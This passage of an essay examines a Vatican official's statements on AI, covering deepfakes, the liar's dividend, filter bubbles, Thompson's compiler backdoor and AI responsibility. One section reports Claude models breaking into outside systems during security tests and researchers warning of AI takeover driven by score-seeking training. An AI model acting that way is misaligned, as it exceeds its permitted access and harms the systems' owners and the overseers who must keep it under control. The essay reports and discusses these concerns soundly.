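Telling people to be more suspicious can also make them reject real videos. If someone with the 79% and 72% success rates scrolled past 100 videos, five of them fake, they would catch three or four of the fakes but also reject about 20 of the 95 real ones. Most of the videos they dismissed as fake would therefore be genuine. Someone who scrolls without thinking about fakes would reject fewer real videos but miss more fake ones. *What I See is What I Hear* cites earlier research that found warnings can make viewers doubt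 authentic clips without making them better at spotting deepfakes.

This evidence largely supports the Vatican's advice, which is to check the source of a statement rather than examine details such as the pope's teeth for signs of fakery. But people only check when they already suspect something, and few would look up a sermon as innocuous as one about supportive women.

### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit a person gets by dismissing real evidence as fake the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on tape, for example, can say that AI made the recording and benefit if viewers believe the claim.

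Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether this works, with five survey experiments on over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving one of four politicians, either from a written report or, in two experiments, from a video. Some then read a response in which the politician called the story false and either stressed how hard it had become to know what is true or blamed political opponents to rally supporters. For comparison, other participants saw no response, a plain denial or an apology.

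Falsely calling a written report fake raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, and a plain denial did no better. The tactic largely failed against video, although blaming opponents helped in one of the two video experiments. A fact-check could erase the gain. General trust in the media did not fall.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians can benefit from calling a real video a deepfake, unlike the earlier result, which suggested that video still held them to account. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in a German-speaking sample a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it online with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Half then read the politician's claim that the clip was a deepfake, and half read an apology. Politicians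 who called the clip a deepfake scored about 1.2 points higher for leadership on a seven-point scale than those who apologized, and viewers were more inclined to think that someone had manipulated it.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Apologizing meant admitting to being drunk at work, so part of the 1.2-point gap probably reflects the harm of confessing rather than the benefit of lying. The researchers' analysis supports this, since viewers' belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the gap. Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared the lie with silence, which is harder for a lie to beat than an apology. The German-speaking participants were also mostly students and judged politicians from another country. A large experiment that compares a deepfake claim with silence, using today's fakes as the background, would be more informative than either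 study.

The risk for the Vatican is that someone will dismiss an unwelcome papal statement as AI-generated. The rule about checking the official website protects against this, because anyone can read the genuine text there. But a pope also makes private remarks, and somebody may record one. If whatever is missing from vatican.va is "most probably a fake", the Vatican could disown a genuine recording simply by not publishing it. Nothing suggests that it has done so, but the rule works better for speeches than for leaks. To check a leak, readers would need independent journalists more than an official list.

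### How closed is a filter bubble?

Ruffini's image of prisoners in filter bubbles is accurate only if algorithms narrow what people see, this narrowing changes what they think, and they find it difficult to get out.

The first claim is partly true. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, who worked with Meta on the 2020 American election, found that the median Facebook user got about half of their feed content from politically like-minded sources and about 15% from sources on the other side. The researchers then cut like-minded content by about a third for some 23,000 users over three months. None of the eight attitudes they measured, including political polarisation, changed noticeably. In a companion experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Polarisation did not fall, and people saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

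One could object that three months is short, and that Meta had made emergency changes to its feed around the election. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published experiments that didn't rely on Meta. Nearly 9,000 people used a copy of YouTube whose recommendations the researchers controlled. Pushing viewers towards one side changed what they watched but had little effect on their political opinions, at least in the short term.

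Two experiments on X give Ruffini more support. In one, published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing fewer posts full of partisan hostility made users feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing more had the opposite effect. In the other, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues. The algorithm also demoted posts by traditional news outlets.

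Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change. While it was on, users had started to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. In a sense they resemble Ruffini's prisoner, except that their own choices now help keep them confined. The experiment supports his complaint about hidden selection more than his concern about bubbles, since the feed shifted opinions on some issues without increasing hostility between the parties. It also can't show whether anyone at X intended the result, so his reference to "ideological interests" goes beyond the data.

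### Is the danger overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because demand is limited. Falsehoods were already plentiful and cheap to produce before AI, and most people ignored them, so producing more would have little effect unless more people wanted them. Making them more convincing would also matter little, because a crude lie is enough for someone who wants to believe it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar view after examining 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024. About half involved no intent to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

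Older research summarised by Schiff and colleagues is consistent with this. It found that false news makes up a small part of most people's reading, reaches mainly strong partisans, and competes with everything else people hear.

Two popular fakes about Pope Leo are good examples for the sceptics because neither needed AI. One was a post on X, viewed more than 12 million times, which claimed that a video showed Leo deliberately looking away from an LGBTQ flag. DW showed that the video was real but the flag was the Italian peace flag. The other was a photograph of Leo with an invented quotation about cruel kings.

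This case for small effects is mostly about changing the minds of voters, who already know a great deal about the candidates. Few people knew much about Leo in May 2025, so a fake sermon had much less to compete with, and it may have been the first thing some viewers heard him "say". The sceptics' case also leaves out harm unrelated to opinion. A parishioner who sends money to a fake Father Capó loses it whether or not deepfakes increase polarisation. And the cost of making fakes does matter to the people who have to deny them, as the dicastery's staff found.

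AI may also be getting more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 on experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with AI models. The conversations changed opinions, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little, as the sceptics had expected. However, the experiments did not test videos in a feed.

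A second reply is that fakes may do indirect harm by leaving people unsure of everything, even if they believe none of the fakes. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told AFP that the false sermons make whatever the pope actually says "less believable". This argument is closest to Ruffini's fear about the loss of a shared reality, but the evidence for it is weaker. Neither experiment on the liar's dividend found that false claims of fakery lowered trust in the media, and the drop in the Munich newspaper's experiment was small. Researchers do not seem to have measured whether the fake sermons changed what Catholics think Leo teaches, or how much they believe his real speeches. A survey asking people to pick out his genuine statements from a mixed list would be more informative than another count of how often the fakes were viewed.

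## Why does he place responsibility on people and not on machines?

Ruffini gave his fullest account of what AI is, and of who answers for it, in his keynote to the Asian bishops in Hong Kong on 10 December 2025. Radio Veritas Asia reported the claims without saying how he connected them, but they fit together as an argument in four steps:

1. Intelligence "cannot be artificial".
2. What people call AI is therefore something else, "calculation" or "a statistical gamble", which is powerful but limited.
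3. Its appearance of neutrality can hide its errors, its speed and the interests of its owners.
4. So the real risks come from "those who own them, those who programme them and those who use them", and not from the machines.

"Gamble" is a fair description of how a language model writes. The model calculates a probability for every word that could come next, picks one, and repeats. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" a probability of 95% and "Sydney" 4%, and once in a while it will pick Sydney. The wrong answer sounds as confident as the right one, which is probably what Ruffini meant by hidden errors. A company can also train its model to favour certain answers, and the reader can't tell that from the wording either.

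In June 2024 he had still put this as a question, asking the Vatican conference on AI whether "we reduce everything to a statistical probability", according to Raviart and Merlo. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note published between the two speeches, warns against assuming that "intelligence" means the same thing for people and for AI. In people it is a faculty of the whole person, while in AI it refers to the performance of tasks. This distinction is more careful than Ruffini's version because it allows both uses of the word.

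At a congress of Catholic universities in Salamanca in November 2025, Ruffini said that true intelligence unites reason, the heart and the capacity to feel, and that love nourishes it, according to the Catholic.net report *Universidades católicas en red por un nuevo humanismo*. The first step of his argument follows almost automatically from that definition, but anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems will readily reject that step.

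Ruffini's conclusion doesn't need the first step. An employer can be responsible for what an intelligent employee does, and an avalanche is dangerous even though it has no intelligence. The third step matters more, because people who take a chatbot's answer as neutral stop asking who built the system and who profits from it. Ruffini raises those questions again by listing owners, programmers and users.

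Cardinal Michael Czerny, head of the Vatican department for human development, was less definite about what machines lack. Speaking at the presentation of Leo XIV's encyclical, he treated the consciousness of AI as a serious and open question (Czerny, 2026, *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*).

### "Knowledge no longer belongs to us"

Four days before that presentation, Ruffini warned the Urbaniana conference against "passively accepting the idea that knowledge no longer belongs to us". According to de Carvalho, he feared that people might then trust "something we ourselves have built" to think for them. In Hong Kong he had assigned responsibility to owners, programmers and users, but here he was talking mostly about users giving up their own thinking.

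Ruffini doesn't make clear who "us" is. He goes on to talk about thinking in the same sentence, so he probably meant that people would give up judging for themselves. He may instead have had the companies in mind, like the physicist Mario Rasetti, who had complained at the June 2024 conference that "knowledge is becoming private property" and gave the example of OpenAI, which began as a non-profit organisation.

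One could object that everybody already depends on other people's knowledge, as a patient who takes an antibiotic rarely knows its chemistry. Ruffini would have to answer that the problem is depending on it "passively". The patient can ask the doctor for reasons, get a second opinion or complain to a regulator, and a chatbot user can at least ask for sources and look them up. The danger is that people stop checking. More accurate systems could make this worse, because checking an answer that is nearly always right feels like a waste of time.

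### Ken Thompson's invisible password

Ruffini cited Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, on the difficulty of trusting other people's code. Thompson made the point in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture for the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He described a way to break into Unix computers that leaves no trace in the code people read.

The trick uses the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs.

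1. Thompson adds lines to the compiler that recognise the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler translates that program, it now inserts a secret password that lets him in as any user.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice those lines. He therefore adds more lines, which recognise the compiler's own source code and insert both sets of additions whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself.
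3. He translates the altered source once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes all his additions from the source.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler still puts the password into every new login program and the whole trick into every new compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code. In the lecture's subtitle, he suggested that it may be "more important to trust the people who wrote the software".

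That subtitle is very close to Ruffini's position. A program can look harmless on inspection and still serve the person who built it, so whether to trust the program depends on whether to trust that person. Ruffini concluded from Thompson that people need discernment, meaning careful moral judgement, and ethical oversight. The lecture supports oversight of builders much better than it supports discernment by users, because even a wise reader would find nothing wrong in Thompson's clean source code.

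Programmers now also have an answer to Thompson's attack. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler presents a test from his 2009 doctoral thesis. In the simplest case, the tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the final binary is identical to the suspect one, the source code accurately describes the program. An attacker could escape detection only by corrupting both compilers. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including one with a deliberate Trojan horse.

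A match proves that people can find out what the compiler does by reading the source, but not that the compiler is harmless. Wheeler thinks complaining about having to trust others is pointless, since everyone must, and recommends "trust, but verify".

Wheeler's remedy doesn't work for AI models. People write the code that trains a model, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and there is no readable source code to compare them with. This gives Ruffini more reason for caution than Thompson had. It also creates a difficulty for Ruffini, because Thompson added his password deliberately, but a trained model can have a fault that nobody wrote or wanted, even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

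### Guardini's new attitude

In Hong Kong, Ruffini also drew on Romano Guardini's call for a new attitude proportionate to the power of technology. The call comes from the ninth of Guardini's *Letters from Lake Como*, written in the 1920s and excerpted online as *Man and Technique* (1994). Guardini believed that the old European culture was dying and that trying to preserve it was useless. He thought people had to accept the new age while staying alert to whatever was inhuman in it. To master the forces that technology had released, they needed "a new human attitude that is a match for them."

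Guardini wrote, "What we need is not less technology but more", then corrected this to stronger, more considered and more human technology. He thought engineers could not produce it by solving technical problems alone, because people themselves had to become freer and more inward.

In Ruffini's argument, Thompson shifts attention from the code to the people behind it, and Guardini describes what those people would have to be like. This helps explain why Ruffini so often answered questions about software by talking about conscience and the heart.

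But Guardini's view fits badly with the claim that the risks do not come from machines. He called the new technical world destructive "because it is not under human control". He wrote that its forces had broken free from the hands of living people and fallen victim to "the demonism of number, machine, and the will for domination". He thought people had already lost control and had a duty to regain it, whereas Ruffini's remark about owners and programmers suggests that somebody still has it.

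### If it is only calculation, how does it prove theorems?

"Calculation" describes how AI works but sets no evident limit on what it can achieve, as the mathematics of 2026 shows. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, followed in November and was also found with AI. "Gamble" is misleading when a separate program checks every line of a proof, because luck then affects only whether the model finds one. Ruffini's point about hidden errors holds up, since OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after publishing them because of a wrong sign.

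Ruffini could accept all this. He said in Hong Kong that AI can help with reasoning, research and translation, but denied that "true wisdom" can come from it. With a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a university would still have to decide whether to spend its money on number theorists or nurses.

The distinction is harder to defend when the task is moral advice. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral and thoughtful than the *New York Times* ethics columnist's. Ruffini could reply that sounding wise is different from being wise, and that a model doesn't have to live with the results of its advice. But then the distinction would not depend on performance, so no future achievement could refute it, and a hospital couldn't use it to predict where a model will do worse than a doctor.

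It can still help the hospital decide who should make the decision. Ruffini said in Salamanca that people must not entrust AI with human decisions that involve morality and telling good from evil. Taken literally, this covers a great many decisions, because choosing which patient a nurse sees first is a moral decision, and so, to a small degree, is ordering the headlines on a news site. He would need to say how far a person may rely on a machine's recommendation before the decision stops being human.

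### When models do what nobody intended

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests and had taken other unintended actions on real websites. Some researchers see the main danger in the systems themselves. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, according to Forbes Australia. Even Leo XIV (2026), when he presented his encyclical, described autonomous weapons as nearly beyond human power to govern.

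The best defense of Ruffini's view separates cause from accountability. When a dog bites a postman, the owner pays for the injury the dog caused. Ruffini's reported statement about where the risks "come from" is incomplete as an account of causes, but much stronger as an account of who must answer for the harm. Nobody at Anthropic chose the break-ins, but people there chose to run the tests, and a court can order a company to pay damages, whereas fining a model would make no sense.

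The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because it seems unfair to blame their makers for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. But the law does not always require blame. In many countries, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, even if the cage was well built. Legislators could treat the most powerful AI systems the same way, so that the companies behind them would pay even for harm they could not have predicted. Ruffini does not seem to have proposed this, though it would fit his principle.

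None of this answers Christiano. Accountability would be worthless after a takeover, so it can help only if the prospect of it makes companies more careful beforehand. They would then need technical methods of control, which have to come from engineers. In their closing statement, the Asian bishops dismissed the problem by declaring, without argument, that AI is not "an existential threat" (Radio Veritas Asia, *FABC-OSC Bishops' Meet Concludes in Hong Kong*, 2025).

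### What he asked for

The wording of Ruffini's appeals comes from Radio Veritas Asia for Hong Kong, April and colleagues for Lipa City in the Philippines, and Raviart and Merlo for the June 2024 Vatican conference.

| Subject | What he asked for | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment | To keep hold of the difference between true and false, right and wrong (Hong Kong) | How to do this with an answer that looks right |
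| AI literacy | Education in critical thinking and in evaluating content (Hong Kong) | Who teaches it, to whom, and who pays |
| Rules | "We need rules, we need ethics" (Lipa City) | Which rules, and who enforces them |
| Church leadership | "Philosophical and theological thinking", with the Church taking part (Lipa City) | What the Church would do that others can't |
| Media workers | How to protect them from the arrival of AI (Vatican) | Any particular measure |
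| Data and algorithms | How to make large platforms "interoperable", so that they do not treat people as "a reservoir of data" (Vatican) | What a law on this would require |

He put the last two as questions rather than proposals, but interoperability is still the most specific item on the list. Interoperable services work with their competitors, so someone on one messaging app can write to a friend on another. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires this of the largest messaging services. Interoperability weakens a platform's owners because users can leave without losing their contacts, but it doesn't stop anyone from collecting data and could give more parties access to the same data. At the same conference Paolo Benanti, a priest who teaches ethics and sits on the United Nations' AI committee, was more direct, calling regulation necessary and comparing the EU's approach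 to traffic laws for cars.

The list doesn't match the Hong Kong argument very well, because Ruffini blamed owners, programmers and users, but discernment and literacy are mainly work for users. His requests that would bind owners and programmers are the vaguest. His audiences partly explain this, since a bishop can start a course on AI but can't rewrite a platform's algorithm. Still, a teenager who believes a chatbot is less responsible than the company that designed it, and the reports don't show Ruffini ranking the two. He would probably have put the owners first, given what he said in Bangalore about the power that comes with owning algorithms.

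The bishops who heard him in Hong Kong proposed to develop Catholic AI tools, digitise Church documents for use in AI systems, teach AI literacy in seminaries and schools, and take part in public policy. They set no dates or budgets in the statement, but Vatican News reported that they would also work on a draft of pastoral guidelines for Asia.

The Vatican has since done most on the request for Church leadership. By November 2026 it had an AI commission spanning several departments, with Czerny as president, according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of 'new forms of slavery' in AI age*. A month earlier the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an organisation concerned about the risks of AI, had praised the Vatican's moral leadership, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. Tegmark was already campaigning on these risks,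 so his praise is better evidence that the Church has gained allies than that it has changed what companies do.

### A gift from God and a human editor

Cardinal Stephen Chow of Hong Kong sounded much warmer about AI than Ruffini at the same meeting. In his homily at the opening Mass, he said AI is "not from the devil" but comes from God to help people, according to Radio Veritas Asia's *Cardinal Chow to Asian Bishops and Communicators* (2025). He called AI a "gift from God" and prayed that the meeting would inspire people to work with it. He also told Catholic media to honour God rather than "funding agents or ideologies", so he too thought people could use AI badly.

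Ruffini had also called AI a gift a month earlier, in Salamanca, where he said that people can use it well or badly and described it as "the daughter of human intelligence, not its substitute". The two men differ mainly in emphasis, since Chow began with where the gift comes from and Ruffini with what people do with it. A Catholic can easily hold both views, because in Catholic belief human ingenuity also comes from God. However, the image of a daughter fits slightly badly with Ruffini's emphasis on human responsibility, because parents do not usually answer for what an adult daughter does.

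Ruffini's department used AI as well as warning about it. In a speech published by Prima Pagina News (2026), Lucio Ruiz, the priest who served under him as its secretary, listed uses for AI in the media, including transcription, translation, cataloguing, searching archives and producing material. He summed up the department's approach in English as "AI assisted, human led", and said that a machine may make suggestions but a person must have the responsibility. He also said that the department's projects include work on C2PA, a technical standard that attaches a signed record of origin to a picture or video. This is a more concrete response to fakes than anything in the reports of Ruffini's speeches, although a record of origin can't show that a picture gives a fair account of events.

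"Human led" applies Ruffini's principle, but it can also put the blame on the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how the human closest to an automated system often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and called this position a "moral crumple zone". An editor who has to approve a hundred machine translations in one shift could easily end up in that position. Ruiz asked who decides, who checks and who answers for the result, but he did not say how many people do the checking or how much time they have.
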